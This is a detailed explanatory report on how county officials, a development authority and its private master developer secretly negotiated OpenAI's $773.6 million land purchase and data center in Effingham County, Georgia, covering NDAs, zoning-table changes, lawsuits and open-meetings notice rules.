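Herndon and Callanan both commented publicly on data centers in April. By then Herndon had been talking to OpenAI for almost six months and Callanan for about three. Neither mentioned the company in their remarks in the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Weighs Data Center Interest in Southeast Georgia* (2026).

According to the Herald, Herndon said the county was not actively recruiting data centers. The Current GA later reported that he said the authority was not actively considering a data center, and that he said it at a town hall in Rincon on April 21. That account is probably wrong. The Herald did not place him at a town hall, and the only one it mentioned was in Savannah, where Connect Savannah's *Data Center Town Hall* (2026) listed an event for April 8. April 21 is more likely the date of the Herald's article, which also appears in the web address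 of the article's photograph. The Current GA has already corrected its earlier report that Callanan attended the supposed Rincon event.

The authority was clearly considering a data center in April, so denying that would have been false. Herndon instead denied recruiting one, which was true only in the narrow sense that Georgia Power had brought OpenAI to him. But he was negotiating with the company several times a week, and the authority planned to offer tax breaks to make Effingham more attractive, which most people would call recruiting.

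County leaders also told the Herald that there were no concrete proposals or confirmed projects. This was probably literally true, since according to Callanan, OpenAI did not offer the county an agreement until about June. But it was misleading, because readers would have concluded that no serious negotiation was under way.

Herndon did disclose that companies had "reached out" and that there had been "several" inquiries. But he described the authority's research as preparation "in case something were to come this direction," which implied that nothing had. That description was more misleading than his careful statement about recruiting.

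Herndon also said that the authority would evaluate any proposal with an emphasis on public transparency. At the time, a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) prevented him from keeping that promise for OpenAI's project. He could have said that the promise didn't cover projects under NDAs without identifying any company, since by his own estimate most of the companies he works with require them.

Callanan's comments were more accurate. He said that discussions about data centers were continuing at the county level and that the county would insist on a closed-loop water system, which OpenAI does plan to use. But he too spoke hypothetically, referring to "any development that comes in" although he was already working on one.

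In May, the Effingham Herald's *Coastal Georgia Debates Data Centers vs. Warehouses* reported that there were "no current public data center proposals" in Effingham or three neighboring counties. This was true only because the Effingham proposal had not been made public. Development authority officials told the newspaper that they considered incentives case by case, looking at jobs, wages and investment. They did not mention that they were then working out incentives for a data center.

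The November plaintiffs allege that officials used the NDAs and misleading public statements to commit fraud and concealment, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Georgia county leaders hit with Mafia-style RICO racketeering lawsuit*. Even if the statements were misleading, they may not meet the legal definition of fraud.

### Could the county have held a general debate?

Residents told Van Brimmer that officials could have discussed data centers at public meetings in the months before the announcement, because the NDAs covered only OpenAI's project. The April article supports their claim, though the text of Herndon's agreement would be the best evidence. Herndon and Callanan spoke on the record about water, taxes and suitable locations for data centers while the NDA was in force, and there is no report that OpenAI objected. The commissioners, who call and run the county's public meetings,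 were even freer to speak if Rahn is right that none of them signed an NDA.

Neighboring counties were already debating data centers. In February, Bulloch County imposed a 90-day moratorium on them to study the issue, and it scheduled a public hearing for May 5, the Statesboro Herald reported. Its commission chairman, David Bennett, said he knew of no proposals there but wanted a plan before considering any. Voters in at least the Republican primary were due to be asked whether Bulloch should allow data centers.

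A debate would have been riskier in Effingham, where officials were trying to win a particular project. It could have led to demands for a moratorium like Bulloch's, and commissioners who knew about OpenAI would have had to listen to residents without telling them why the question was urgent. These risks help explain why officials might have avoided a debate, though residents would have wanted one for the same reasons.

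Callanan gave The Atlanta Journal-Constitution a different reason, saying that a public discussion was unnecessary because officials considered the county's industrial zoning rules "pretty tough" and "stronger than everyone else's." He said the rules would adequately protect the community if a data center came.

Bulloch was asking whether residents wanted a data center at all, which even strict rules on noise and distance from houses could not settle. Some of Callanan's colleagues were also less confident in the rules once the project became public. On August 4, Commissioner Beth Helmly proposed discussing a moratorium on further data centers and revisiting some of the ordinances.

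Burdette thought residents were holding data centers to a different standard. He told them that if the county had announced a warehouse on land already zoned for warehouses, "no one would have said anything about it." Gordy agreed, and said the reason was that residents cared about data centers. Effingham's officials should have known that well before July from the dispute in neighboring Bulloch.

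### The last two weeks

Part of the secret came out in early July. The Current GA had noticed a brief mention of OpenAI on Governor Kemp's schedule and obtained a one-page memo about his private meeting with the company and Georgia Power (Buis, 2026, *Few Details Emerge From Kemp's Private Meeting With OpenAI and Georgia Power*). Buis dated the meeting to May 20, while The Current GA's August investigation dated it to May 6.

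The memo's topics included potential locations, jobs and OpenAI's timeline, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County*. Readers could now learn of the company's plans for Georgia but still had no confirmation that it had chosen Effingham.

OpenAI released Herndon from his NDA on July 13. If nothing else bound him to secrecy, he could have told residents about the project that day, eight days before his board voted on it. But the authority's agenda for the July 21 meeting still referred to the project only by its codename, "Project Gateway."

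On Monday, July 20, county officials told the Effingham Herald that a deal was ready to announce. They demanded that the newspaper hold the story until the day after the vote, The Current GA reported. Companies and governments often use such embargoes to give reporters time to prepare, but this one also covered a public meeting. A story on the newspaper's website that day could have told residents about the vote a day before it took place.

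Gordy first heard about the data center at church on Wednesday evening, July 22. By then the authority had approved the agreement.

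## Who controlled the land, and how did OpenAI get it?

The development authority had handed sales at the industrial park to its master developer, a private real estate business based in Denver, so OpenAI negotiated with that business for public land. OpenAI's affiliate Octans paid $773.6 million in July 2026. More than half of the money went to the master developer or to others on its behalf. Residents did not learn this until November.

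### How the authority came to own the site

The authority identified the land in 2004 and bought it two years later from International Paper for about $31 million, the Effingham Herald reported. It had first condemned the property, using its power to take private land for a public purpose and pay the owner. Over the following years, the authority considered several uses, including recreation, for the tract, which was then called Research Forest.

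The authority first tried to develop the land alone. But Herndon told the Herald that it lacked the staff and money to develop roughly 2,600 acres, and it still owed money from the purchase. On February 18, 2016, its board voted 7-1 to bring in OmniTRAX and Broe Real Estate Group. The authority would recover its costs as land sold, spend nothing more on infrastructure, and take a share of the profit once the companies had recouped their investment.

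The partners expected to attract manufacturers, processors and distributors, according to MRO Magazine's *OmniTRAX and Effingham County Industrial Development Authority Launch Public/Private Partnership* (2016). More than two years later, they had no tenants. Jacob Lang, who had joined the authority's board after the vote, said OmniTRAX had invested about $2 million, while taxpayers had paid more than $5 million in interest on the loans for the land. He wanted the whole agreement "tightened up and made more equitable," according to the Effingham Herald's *IDA rejects amendment to Master Development Plan for industrial hub*. A logistics company signed on as the park's lead tenant in October 2019, according to Railway Track & Structures (2019).

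### What the 2016 agreement handed over

The agreement runs for 75 years, until about 2091. It made the companies the authority's "sole and exclusive agent" for the land, so the authority could not hire a competing firm to sell it. It also made them the authority's attorney-in-fact, which meant a private company could sign legal documents in the name of a public body and commit it to a sale.

A public board selling its own land would normally discuss offers and vote on them at meetings with an agenda and minutes. The agreement let the master developer choose which buyers to approach, set the terms and sign the contract without those steps, or "without transparency," as the Herald put it. The county reviewed each project's site plan only after the buyer and the use were settled.

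The authority kept the power to offer tax incentives and held title to the land until a sale. It could also refuse to change the agreement. In 2018 OmniTRAX asked to delay widening a road beside the park until June 2019, and the board rejected the request.

The most detailed public description of how sales worked is a letter about the park's taxes by Matthew Joe (2025), a lawyer for the master developer. He wrote that his client had a contractual right to sell or lease the land, but had never used it, and never would, without the authority's "involvement and cooperation." He said the right existed largely for convenience, so that the two could close deals quickly. He added that an agent has a legal duty to act in good faith for its principal, and that the master developer could not use the land for its own business.

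His assurance describes how the master developer usually acts, but does not limit its power. It also does not mean the public had a say, because Herndon could be involved in a sale without the board discussing it at a meeting.

### A dispute over who really owned the park

Joe was responding to the county's board of tax assessors, which thought the master developer had so much control over the land that it was effectively the owner. Land that the authority owns is normally exempt from property tax, but in late 2025 the assessors billed the master developer $4.39 million.

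According to the Effingham County Board of Tax Assessors' *Settlement Agreement* (2026), an unsigned draft, the assessors argued that the 2016 agreement had made the company the "constructive" owner, meaning the owner in substance though not on paper. The company and the authority answered that the company was only an agent. Under the draft, the assessors would accept $250,000 for 2025 and list the authority as the owner again, and the company would admit nothing.

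The draft mentions a hearing on the dispute set for March 6, 2026, when OpenAI was already negotiating for part of the same land. A settlement would have removed doubt about who owned it. But the draft does not mention OpenAI or any data center, and the dispute began months before the company contacted the authority.

On October 21, 2025, nine days before OpenAI first met the authority, the elected county commission considered an agreement to extend the park's main road. The county would pay for construction and recover up to $4.5 million from the master developer and the authority, at $50,000 for each developable acre sold in one part of the park (Danielle Carver, *Approval of Reimbursement Agreement for Gateway Parkway Extension Project*, 2025). About 90 acres would have to be sold for the county to recover the full $4.5 million.

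County Manager Tim Callanan told the Herald that the county has little to do with development decisions at the park. The Current GA (2026) reported that he opened a workshop for residents in late August by recounting the authority's history and stressing its independence from the commission. The commission did not choose the park's buyers, but under the road agreement, which county staff recommended, it would have had a financial interest in how quickly the land sold.

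### Three negotiations at once

OpenAI's parallel talks of early 2026 led to separate agreements on land, electricity and taxes.

| Subject | Who negotiated with OpenAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Broe Real Estate Group, for the master developer | Purchase agreements in May and July 2026 (alleged); deed on July 24 (alleged) |
| Electricity | Georgia Power | Draft contract filed July 15; state staff finished their review August 26 |
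| Taxes and investment | Herndon, with Callanan working on the figures | MOU approved July 21 |

The authority had an interest in two of these negotiations but conducted only one itself. Herndon negotiated the tax terms, while Broe, as the authority's agent, handled the sale of the authority's land. As a result, The Current GA found, Herndon had to ask for assurances about the sale of land that his own agency owned. Joe had written that the authority was "fully apprised and involved" in every closing, the final step of a sale. That may be true, but the authority evidently was not fully informed of or involved in the bargaining beforehand.

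The deal depended on the land, the electricity and the tax break. OpenAI had little use for the 1,400 acres without electricity, and Georgia Power's contract was for a campus on that site. The tax break was less clearly essential, since OpenAI could have afforded to build without one, but the authority was competing with other locations and thought it needed to offer something.

Only OpenAI took part in all three negotiations, so it knew best when the whole deal would be ready. It told the county that it expected to sign in either July or October, and the two sides settled on July 21.

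### From purchase agreement to deed

In March 2026, The Current GA found that "the agreement covering the 1,400 acres" had moved forward, the first reported step toward a sale. It did not say who signed the agreement or what they committed to.

The residents who sued in November allege that the master developer signed purchase agreements with Octans in May and July, before the authority formally considered the project, according to IBTimes UK. If so, a private company had agreed to sell public land up to two and a half months before the public board voted on anything involving OpenAI. The 2016 agreement appears to have allowed this. The reports on the complaint do not describe the contracts' terms. They may have let OpenAI withdraw if the power or tax negotiations failed, which would have made sense for a buyer that needed the land, the power and the tax deal.

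The authority still owned the site on July 22, when the county named it as the owner on a state form, The Current GA reported. Infobae reported that the complaint dates the deed to July 24, three days after the vote, and gives the area as 1,440 acres. That was about two-thirds of the 2,140 acres the authority had left in the park, according to draft tax terms filed with Joe's letter. State staff took another month to finish reviewing the electricity contract, so OpenAI must have been confident it would get the power.

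### What OpenAI paid, and who received it

The deed gives the price as $10, according to the complaint, but the authority may have received more. Deeds often state a token sum to keep the real price out of the public land records. A draft deed for another property nearby, the City of Savannah's *Quitclaim Deed* (2024), uses the customary wording of ten dollars "and other good and valuable consideration." In law, consideration means what each side gives in a bargain, so the second half of the phrase covers whatever the buyer actually paid.

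Octans paid $773.6 million, according to financial documents described in the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI paid $773M for Effingham land, records show* (2026). The authority received about $346.5 million, and another $406 million went to the master developer's company, Savannah Industrial Development, or to others on its behalf. These payments total about $21 million less than the full price.

OpenAI paid about $537,000 an acre, compared with the roughly $12,000 an acre the authority had paid in 2006. Amazon's data center division paid roughly $270 million for 985 acres in rural Lamar County, south of Atlanta, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026), or about $274,000 an acre. Amazon's site was also in an industrial park with few obstacles to a data center. OpenAI paid almost twice as much per acre as Amazon, but the authority's share was about $241,000 an acre,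 somewhat less than Amazon paid.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that companies often want secrecy so that land prices don't jump when their plans become known. That reason was weak here because one seller controlled the whole site and was already negotiating with OpenAI. If secrecy had lowered the price anyway, the authority would probably have been among those who lost money.

According to Joe's letter, when land is sold, the authority first receives a base price, adjusted for the deal's economic benefits. The master developer then recovers its investment in the park and takes a portion of what remains. Joe did not give the percentages, so it is impossible to tell how much of the $406 million was profit and how much repaid earlier spending.

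Some payments that look like the master developer's own expenses also count as investment, including its payments to the county under Effingham County's *Gateway Parkway Extension from Effingham Parkway to Hodgeville Road Reimbursement Agreement* (2025) and the yearly payments proposed to settle the tax dispute. The developer can recover these from land sales before it shares the profit, so the authority may bear part of the cost.

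On August 20, Herndon told a meeting of the authority that its public funds had grown by $350 million after the sale, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Land Sale Could Bring $38.6M in Effingham Tax Relief*. That figure was accurate for the authority's own money, but it was less than half of the price OpenAI paid. The authority's share could still run the county government for about four years, which was a lot for "an obscure, unelected public board to control," as The Current GA's *Effingham promises homeowner tax breaks from part of OpenAI windfall* (2026) put it.

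The authority will probably have to take back title to the land, though not control of the site, for OpenAI to get its promised tax break. The Current GA could not establish when this would happen or whether it would involve any payment.

### "I inherited the agreement"

Herndon became chief executive after the authority signed the 2016 agreement, and none of the current board members voted on it. "There's some good and bad in the agreement, but the agreement is the agreement," Herndon told the Herald. He said the authority had handled OpenAI's project by the same process it had used at the park for years. The warehouses already there support his account, and nobody designed the arrangement to hide a data center.

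The authority's share of this one sale was about 11 times what it had paid for the entire park. The master developer deserves some credit for preparing the site, but Georgia Power brought OpenAI to Effingham.

Critics had objected to the arrangement long before OpenAI appeared. Lang thought the authority had given up too much for what it got in return, and the tax assessors thought it had kept ownership in name only. Their complaints are more serious because the authority had used a government power to obtain the land and taxpayers had paid the interest. Opponents of the data center have since asked a judge to void the sale without a trial, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal* (2026).

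Herndon's defense explains why a private company sold the land, and he could not have taken back the power to sell it without the company's consent. But the two sides had amended the agreement before, and Joe wrote that they would probably amend it again if the park became taxable. The agreement also did not require the authority to give OpenAI a tax break. Herndon told the Herald that the authority chose to offer one because the project was large and he expected it to bring in more money over time.

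## Why did the data center need no rezoning?

OpenAI did not need the county commission to rezone its site or approve the use, because the land had been zoned industrial since 2006 and the county's rules reportedly already permitted data centers there by right. The commission kept amending those rules after OpenAI arrived. On August 4, 2026, about two weeks after the project was announced, it adopted an ordinance to allow data centers on industrial land, although officials had said they were already allowed there.

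### How the table works

Effingham County's zoning ordinance divides the county into districts, and its table of permitted uses shows what owners may build in each one. A "P" means a use is permitted by right, and a "C" means it is conditional. The county's undated draft *Amendment to Appendix C, Article IV, Section 4.1* lists warehouses as P in both the light and heavy industrial districts, and shipping container facilities as C in both. The county prohibits any use that isn't in the table unless the commission amends the text, according to the copy of the county code in Zoneomics' *Uses Permitted in Districts*.

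A company that wants to build a warehouse submits a site plan, and the county checks it against fixed rules on matters such as buffers and setbacks. A company that wants to store shipping containers next door would have to apply for a conditional use, with a traffic study, and go before the planning board and then the county commission, under a draft Effingham County rule. The commissioners can refuse the application. In deciding, they may weigh traffic, noise, dust, lighting, working hours and whether the yard is compatible with the land around it, according to another draft, the county's *Amendment to Part II, Appendix C, Article V*.

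A rezoning cannot take effect until the planning commission has had a chance to review it, according to Effingham County's *Establishment of Districts*. Residents often first hear of a large project at this stage, because the company has to request the rezoning and put its plans on a public agenda.

The data center was a use permitted by right, so it needed no rezoning application. Such an application would have made the plan public by the time it reached the planning board. OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements were therefore much more effective than they would have been at a site that needed rezoning. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution pointed out that confidentiality limits public knowledge most when a project needs no zoning change.

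Permitting some uses by right lets owners know what they can build before they buy, and keeps officials from granting one company what they refuse another. County Manager Tim Callanan told the Effingham Herald that the industrial park's existing warehouses had also needed no county approval beyond site plan review. He said OpenAI was "simply" building 4 million square feet of data center where someone would probably have built 8 million square feet of warehouses.

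He was right about the procedure, but the data center would need 3.2 gigawatts of electricity, far more than a warehouse. As Callanan described it, the listing also didn't distinguish data centers by size, so the county would have permitted both a small building full of servers and the largest electricity customer in Georgia.

### When data centers entered the table

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the county added the first version of the table, which included data centers, to its zoning law in late 2024. The Effingham Herald gave later dates, reporting that in January 2025 commissioners unanimously approved a table that permitted data centers on light industrial land, and that they extended this permission to heavy industrial land that April.

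Both accounts could be right about the first version, because commissioners normally introduce an ordinance at one meeting and vote on it at another. They may have taken up the table in December and approved it in January. The Herald's dates are more useful because they distinguish between light and heavy industrial land, and OpenAI's site reportedly includes both. By those dates, the county permitted data centers on light industrial land about nine months before OpenAI first met with the development authority, and on heavy industrial land about six months before. Both intervals are shorter than the year that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

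The table drew little attention. It ran to ten pages, and data centers were one entry among many. The only public discussion of them as a permitted use was during a Georgia Power presentation at the February 2025 retreat in Atlanta.

Callanan told the Herald that the county had taken "a fairly standard list" of uses and had not specifically chosen to include data centers. "It wasn't by request," he said. He also argued that the listing had changed little, because the county would probably have treated a data center as a heavy industrial use anyway.

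The second argument is weaker than the first. A marked-up draft from early 2026, also titled *Amendment to Part II, Appendix C, Article V*, shows the county's older industrial rules alongside proposed changes. The older rules listed warehousing, research facilities and the manufacture of computer equipment, but not data centers. For an unlisted use, the planning board and the commissioners had to review a site plan. The commissioners then decided whether the use was similar enough to a listed one to be permitted by right. If not, they could reject it or attach conditions.

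They would have had to decide whether a data center resembled a warehouse, and they might well have decided that it did. The owner would also have had to submit a traffic study, the proposed hours of operation, and a plan to reduce any noise expected to exceed 55 decibels at the property line. Once the table listed data centers, that decision was no longer needed.

### Routine revision or a plan?

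The dates make it very unlikely that commissioners first listed data centers for OpenAI's benefit. No one has reported any contact between the company and the county before the fall of 2025. The county also had an ordinary reason to rewrite its zoning laws, which dated from when it was mostly farmland. It was revising far more than the rules for industrial land.

Someone may still have wanted data centers in general. In February 2025, Georgia Power gave a presentation about generating more electricity for data centers across the state. That was too late to prompt the first listing, but by the Herald's dates it was about two months before the county extended the listing to heavy industrial land. Callanan also knew the industry from working for Berkeley County, South Carolina, where Google opened two of its first data centers in an industrial park. He thought they had been good neighbors. Neither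 fact shows that anyone asked for the listing or planned it.

The undated draft of the table has no row for data centers, which slightly complicates Callanan's account. Someone either added them after this draft or removed them from an earlier version. If the draft came first, the county may have added them when it consulted a standard list from elsewhere, as Callanan suggested.

Routine revision is the best explanation, though it does not excuse the lack of debate. Other coastal governments held similar votes in the open. In December 2025, the planning commission of Port Wentworth, a small city near Savannah, unanimously rejected a proposal to define data centers in its zoning ordinance, according to The Current GA (2025). The city attorney had repeatedly told the commissioners that a definition was "not an approval of data centers." The city council adopted the definition anyway, along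 with rules for building and operating data centers.

In Glynn County, farther down the coast, planning commissioners unanimously asked for a 120-day moratorium in March 2026 so a working group could strengthen a proposed data center ordinance. The Current GA (2026) reported that the county commission refused and adopted the ordinance with one change, a requirement to limit drinking water use. Residents lost both arguments, but they knew about the rules and could try to change them before a particular company had anything at stake.

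Effingham voted earlier, when fewer people on the coast were thinking about data centers. Its officials may not have noticed the entry either. By April 2026, though, Callanan was telling the Effingham Herald that the county could set terms for any newcomer through a water and sewer agreement. This gave the county some control over a project, but residents would have no formal part in the negotiations.

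### The rules kept changing

The county revised the table at least twice more in 2025. In July, commissioners considered a version that Chelsie Fernald (2025), the county's planning manager, described in a *Staff Report* as "more comprehensive." A steering committee reviewing the zoning ordinance had helped prepare this version. Fernald wrote that the table would promote transparency and make the rules easier for the public to use.

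The next revision came before commissioners for a second reading on December 16, 2025, less than seven weeks after OpenAI first met the development authority. It added a column for I-1, an older industrial category that the county no longer assigns but some parcels still have. According to Fernald's report, I-1 land would get the same uses as heavy industrial land. If heavy industrial land already allowed data centers, the revision would have allowed them on I-1 land too.

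That could matter a lot, depending on how the county classified OpenAI's site. Callanan said only that it became industrial in 2006, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described it as zoned for both light and heavy industry. The old I-1 rules listed light and heavy uses separately, so that description would fit an I-1 site as well as it would fit a site split between the newer districts. If the site is I-1, the January and April 2025 listings may not have covered it, and the table may have applied to it only after OpenAI's first contact.

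In early 2026, the staff proposed another change to the I-1 rules, which would delete the district's own list of uses and refer readers to the table instead, "to reduce conflict" between the two (Effingham County, 2026). Staff presented the change at a workshop on February 21, and the commission gave it a first reading on March 3. By then Callanan was in the talks with OpenAI, and some commissioners knew about them or soon would.

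The wording of these amendments suggests they were routine updates. The December revision also covered car brokers, mulching, cemeteries and people who work from home, and Fernald's report did not mention data centers. The revision made natural gas power plants a permitted use on industrial land. OpenAI plans to buy its power from Georgia Power, so this change was probably not made for its project, although some data centers do generate their own electricity.

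Even so, the commission was still changing the rules for industrial land while OpenAI was negotiating to buy some, and residents had no way of knowing why those changes might matter. This weakens the county's simplest defense, that it had settled the zoning long before OpenAI appeared, although that was true of the first listing.

### What did Ordinance 2026-352 change?

Commissioners gave final approval to Ordinance 2026-352 on August 4, 2026. The commission introduces zoning changes at one meeting and votes on them at a later one. Because it usually meets on the first and third Tuesdays of the month, it probably introduced the ordinance no later than July 21, the day before OpenAI's announcement.

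Press accounts of the ordinance are hard to reconcile with earlier reporting. CBS News' *Effingham County residents sue over zoning change* (2026) said it added data centers to the permitted uses for land already zoned for industry. The Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Residents Sue Over Data Center Zoning Change* (2026) said it allowed them in areas that had not permitted them before. But the Herald had reported in July that the county had permitted data centers on industrial land since 2025.

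| Version | What it did for data centers |
|---|---|
| January 2025 (late 2024 in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution) | Permitted them on light industrial land |
| April 2025 | Permitted them on heavy industrial land |
| July 2025, proposed | Unclear; the staff report describes a fuller table without mentioning them |
| December 2025, proposed | Gave I-1 land the same uses as heavy industrial land |
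| August 2026, Ordinance 2026-352 | Permitted them on industrial land, according to press accounts |

At least three explanations would reconcile these accounts. The county may have replaced the whole table in a regular revision, with data centers still in it. It may have extended the permission to land the earlier tables did not cover, such as I-1 parcels. Or one of the later versions may have omitted data centers, so the county had to put them back.

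The first two are more likely. On July 28, a week before the vote, the Herald quoted Callanan as saying that data centers were already permitted in industrial zoning. OpenAI seems to have believed this too, since Octans allegedly received the deed on July 24, and a buyer is unlikely to spend $773.6 million on land before it has the right to use it. But Callanan and OpenAI could both have been wrong, or could have been counting on the new ordinance to pass. Comparing the ordinance's text with the table in force in July would settle the question, but the press accounts quote neither.

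Even if the change was minor, the timing was damaging because the commission voted on data center zoning, allegedly without a hearing, just after residents had asked at an open house why nobody had consulted them.

### The September suit

Three residents, Michelle Finch-Mincey, Lehman Mincey Jr. and Raymond Carver, sued the county in Effingham County Superior Court on September 2. They argue that the county's zoning ordinance required two public hearings before the August vote, one before the planning board and one before the county commission, and allege that neither took place. They also rely on Georgia's Zoning Procedures Law, which requires local governments to hold a hearing before certain zoning actions.

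Unlike a hearing, the two readings that the commission gives an ordinance need not include time for the public to speak about it. Commissioners can introduce a measure at one meeting and adopt it at the next. The planning board's hearing would also have come first, giving residents more warning.

The residents want a judge to declare the ordinance invalid and stop the county from relying on it until the county completes the required steps. They also seek attorney fees over alleged violations of the Open Meetings Act. They have not sued OpenAI or asked the court to halt Project Camellia. One of their lawyers, Greg Gilluly, told Maggie Lee of The Current GA that they filed the suit "to attack the process here," not AI in general.

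Carver lives near the site and said he moved there for the quiet. The complaint says the campus would be next to neighborhoods and an elementary school, and that the change could harm the plaintiffs' health and property values. It also claims, among other things, that Callanan signed a nondisclosure agreement with OpenAI and that commissioners weakened the planning board's role in zoning without following their own rules.

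The early 2026 draft of the I-1 rules gives some support to part of the last claim. It removed the planning board from decisions on conditional and unlisted uses, leaving them to the commissioners. The draft does not show whether the county followed the right procedure when it considered this change, which the plaintiffs dispute. The county told Lee that it does not comment on pending litigation, and it had not filed a response when the Herald reported on the suit.

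If the residents win, the effect on OpenAI will depend on the county's earlier zoning tables. The county's draft zoning ordinances include a clause repealing any older ordinance that conflicts with them. A ruling that voided Ordinance 2026-352 would normally void its repeal clause too, bringing the previous table back into force. If that table permitted data centers on the site, OpenAI could still build as planned, even though the court had ruled that the county broke the rules.

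The result could be more serious if the earlier tables did not cover the site or had the same alleged defect. If no valid table permitted data centers there, OpenAI would need the commission to approve the use or change the rules. Fernald's reports for the July and December 2025 votes list reviews by county staff and, in July, the steering committee, but none by the planning board. The board may still have held a hearing, but the omission gives the plaintiffs' lawyers a reason to check.

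Even then, commissioners could hold the two hearings and adopt the same rule again. They probably would, since they unanimously approved the campus's preliminary site plan in November. The suit is therefore more likely to delay the project than to stop it. But it could give residents the hearing they never had, where commissioners would have to defend their decision.

### Three reviews of how to build, not whether

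After the announcement, OpenAI still had to complete a Development of Regional Impact (DRI) review, followed by two county reviews. For the DRI review, the Coastal Regional Commission, a regional planning body, studied the campus's likely effects on traffic, the environment and public services and recommended ways to reduce them. It released its final report on August 26, four weeks after the county submitted the second form. Callanan said the report was the last thing the county needed before it could approve the preliminary site plan, according to Bryan County News' *Georgia Power, OpenAI contract approved, plus final DRI report released* (2026).

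The preliminary site plan shows where the buildings, roads and buffers will go. Commissioners check whether the layout meets the county's requirements, such as the distance between buildings and the property line. OpenAI's representative, Richard Modliszewski, told them that many engineering details would have to wait for the next stage, the Statesboro Herald reported in *Effingham delays vote on site plan* (2026).

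That stage is the development plan, which must meet detailed rules on matters such as wetlands and stormwater. Before the campus can open, the county must also review its water and sewer service, building safety and fire protection.

These reviews can improve a project considerably. Before the November vote, commissioners pressed OpenAI to go beyond the county's design standards, and the company extended a 20-foot-high earth bank to block noise. But each review treats a data center as an acceptable use of the land. The DRI is advisory, and in its own reviews the county checks a plan against rules that already allow data centers there. If a plan met those rules and commissioners rejected it because they did not want a data center, OpenAI would have good grounds to sue.

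In a conditional-use review under the county's draft factors, commissioners would have considered whether the campus was compatible with its surroundings, which include homes and a school. They could have found it compatible, given the industrial zoning and the warehouses already in the park. But residents could have argued their case before the development authority signed anything.

### Making data centers a conditional use

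Residents asked for this change in October, as commissioners advanced a broader zoning update, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County Faces Calls for Stricter Data Center Rules* (2026). On November 17, the commission heard a proposal to make data centers a conditional use. Its two-meeting rule meant it could not adopt the proposal that night, so the vote was due on December 3, the AJC reported.

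The proposal is aimed at future projects. Attention to OpenAI's campus has led to speculation that other technology companies will consider Effingham. Under the existing rules, one of them could build on suitable industrial land in the same way. A conditional-use rule would not stop a development authority from negotiating in secret beforehand, but the company would know that it would have to face residents later and might be refused.

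OpenAI would probably escape the new rule. It bought its land and won approval for its site plan while the county treated data centers as permitted by right, and it could argue that the county cannot change the rules for a project already under way. That argument would be weaker if the September plaintiffs won and the court found that no valid ordinance had permitted the campus. OpenAI might then have to apply for a conditional use, as a new developer would.

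## Did the vote of July 21 comply with Georgia's open-government laws?

The development authority probably gave enough notice of its July 21 meeting, because Georgia law requires only 24 hours when a board meets outside its regular schedule. The agenda, the closed session and the land sale are easier to challenge. In September, opponents asked a judge to void the land transfer and the agreement with OpenAI, but the judge had not ruled as of mid-November.

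### The meeting

The board would normally have met on Thursday, July 23, but two people familiar with the planning told The Current GA that OpenAI chose Tuesday, July 21, instead. Three business days before the meeting, the authority emailed the time and agenda to seven people. The newsroom identified five of them: the past and current heads of the Chamber of Commerce, the editor of the Effingham Herald, Herndon and Callanan. Herndon and Callanan already knew about the deal because they had worked on it.

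The Herald, a weekly newspaper that runs the county's legal notices, had published on July 15, before the email went out. Its next issue was due on July 22, the day after the vote. The Effingham County Industrial Development Authority posted a notice on its building but not on its website or Facebook page. It announced the project on the website on July 22.

The agenda listed a discussion and vote on "Project Gateway." Three OpenAI representatives came to the meeting that Tuesday evening, and no member of the public did. The board approved the MOU unanimously. The residents who sued in November allege that it spent more than an hour in private before the vote, Infobae reported.

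Herndon told The Current GA that all of his board's meetings are open, in keeping with state law, and that few people attend them. The newsroom had previously found that the authority rarely posts its meetings online, which may help explain the low attendance.

### Was three business days enough?

Georgia's Open Meetings Act governs how public bodies meet, and its Open Records Act governs access to their documents. Legislators comprehensively revised both in 2012 (LegiScan, *GA HB397*, 2012). State courts have long recognized a "strong public policy" in favor of open government, according to Canfield's *Open Government Guide* (2025). That gives judges a reason to interpret unclear wording in the public's favor.

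The Open Meetings Act applies to county authorities as well as elected commissions, so the development authority had to follow it. Justia's *GA Code § 50-14-1* (2023) sets different notice rules for regular meetings and all others.

| | Regular meeting | Any other meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | One week | 24 hours, or less in declared special circumstances |
| Notice at the usual meeting place | Required | Required where the legal newspaper prints fewer than four times a week |
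| Notice on the agency's website | Required if it has one | Not required |
| Notice to the press | Not required | To the legal newspaper; where it prints fewer than four times a week, only to local media that have asked in writing |

Georgia probably required only 24 hours' notice of the July 21 meeting because, according to The Current GA, the board met outside its regular schedule. The authority gave three business days' notice. The Current GA compared this with the seven days that Georgia requires and reported that an agency must also post notice on its website, but both are rules for regular meetings.

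The plaintiffs could reply that this was the regular July meeting on a different date. If a board can avoid the one-week rule by moving a meeting two days, the rule does little to protect the public. The Act lets agencies cancel or postpone a regular meeting but does not mention holding one early. Still, the 24-hour rule covers every meeting except a regularly scheduled one for which the agency has already given notice. That wording seems broad enough to include a moved meeting, so the authority has the better argument.

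Some officials read the law even more leniently. *Open Meetings/Records*, a guide to the Act from Gwinnett County, near Atlanta, gives 24 hours as the required notice for regular meetings too.

The newspaper's printing schedule probably doesn't help the plaintiffs either. In counties with only a weekly paper, a notice posted for 24 hours at the usual meeting place is enough, unless local media have asked to be told directly. A newspaper that receives a notice must also give the information to anyone who asks. A resident could have called the Herald to find out when the board was meeting, but would have needed a reason to call.

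The authority may have broken a different rule, which requires agencies to post the dates of their regular meetings on their websites at least a week ahead. If the authority rarely did this, Herndon's statement that it follows state law is doubtful. But that failure would not necessarily invalidate a vote at a special meeting.

The Act doesn't prohibit a company from choosing the date of a public vote, but OpenAI's choice mattered because it put the vote before the Herald's next issue and the board's usual meeting day.

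### Was "Project Gateway" an adequate agenda item?

Georgia's Open Meetings Act requires an agency to make available, before any meeting, an agenda of "all matters expected to come before" it. The agency must provide the agenda on request and post it at the meeting site as far in advance as reasonably possible. The Act does not specify how much detail each item needs.

The authority can argue that it listed the item and that the law required nothing more. The Act even allows a board to consider and vote on a matter missing from the agenda if it becomes necessary to address it during the meeting, so it would be odd to void a vote on an item that the board listed.

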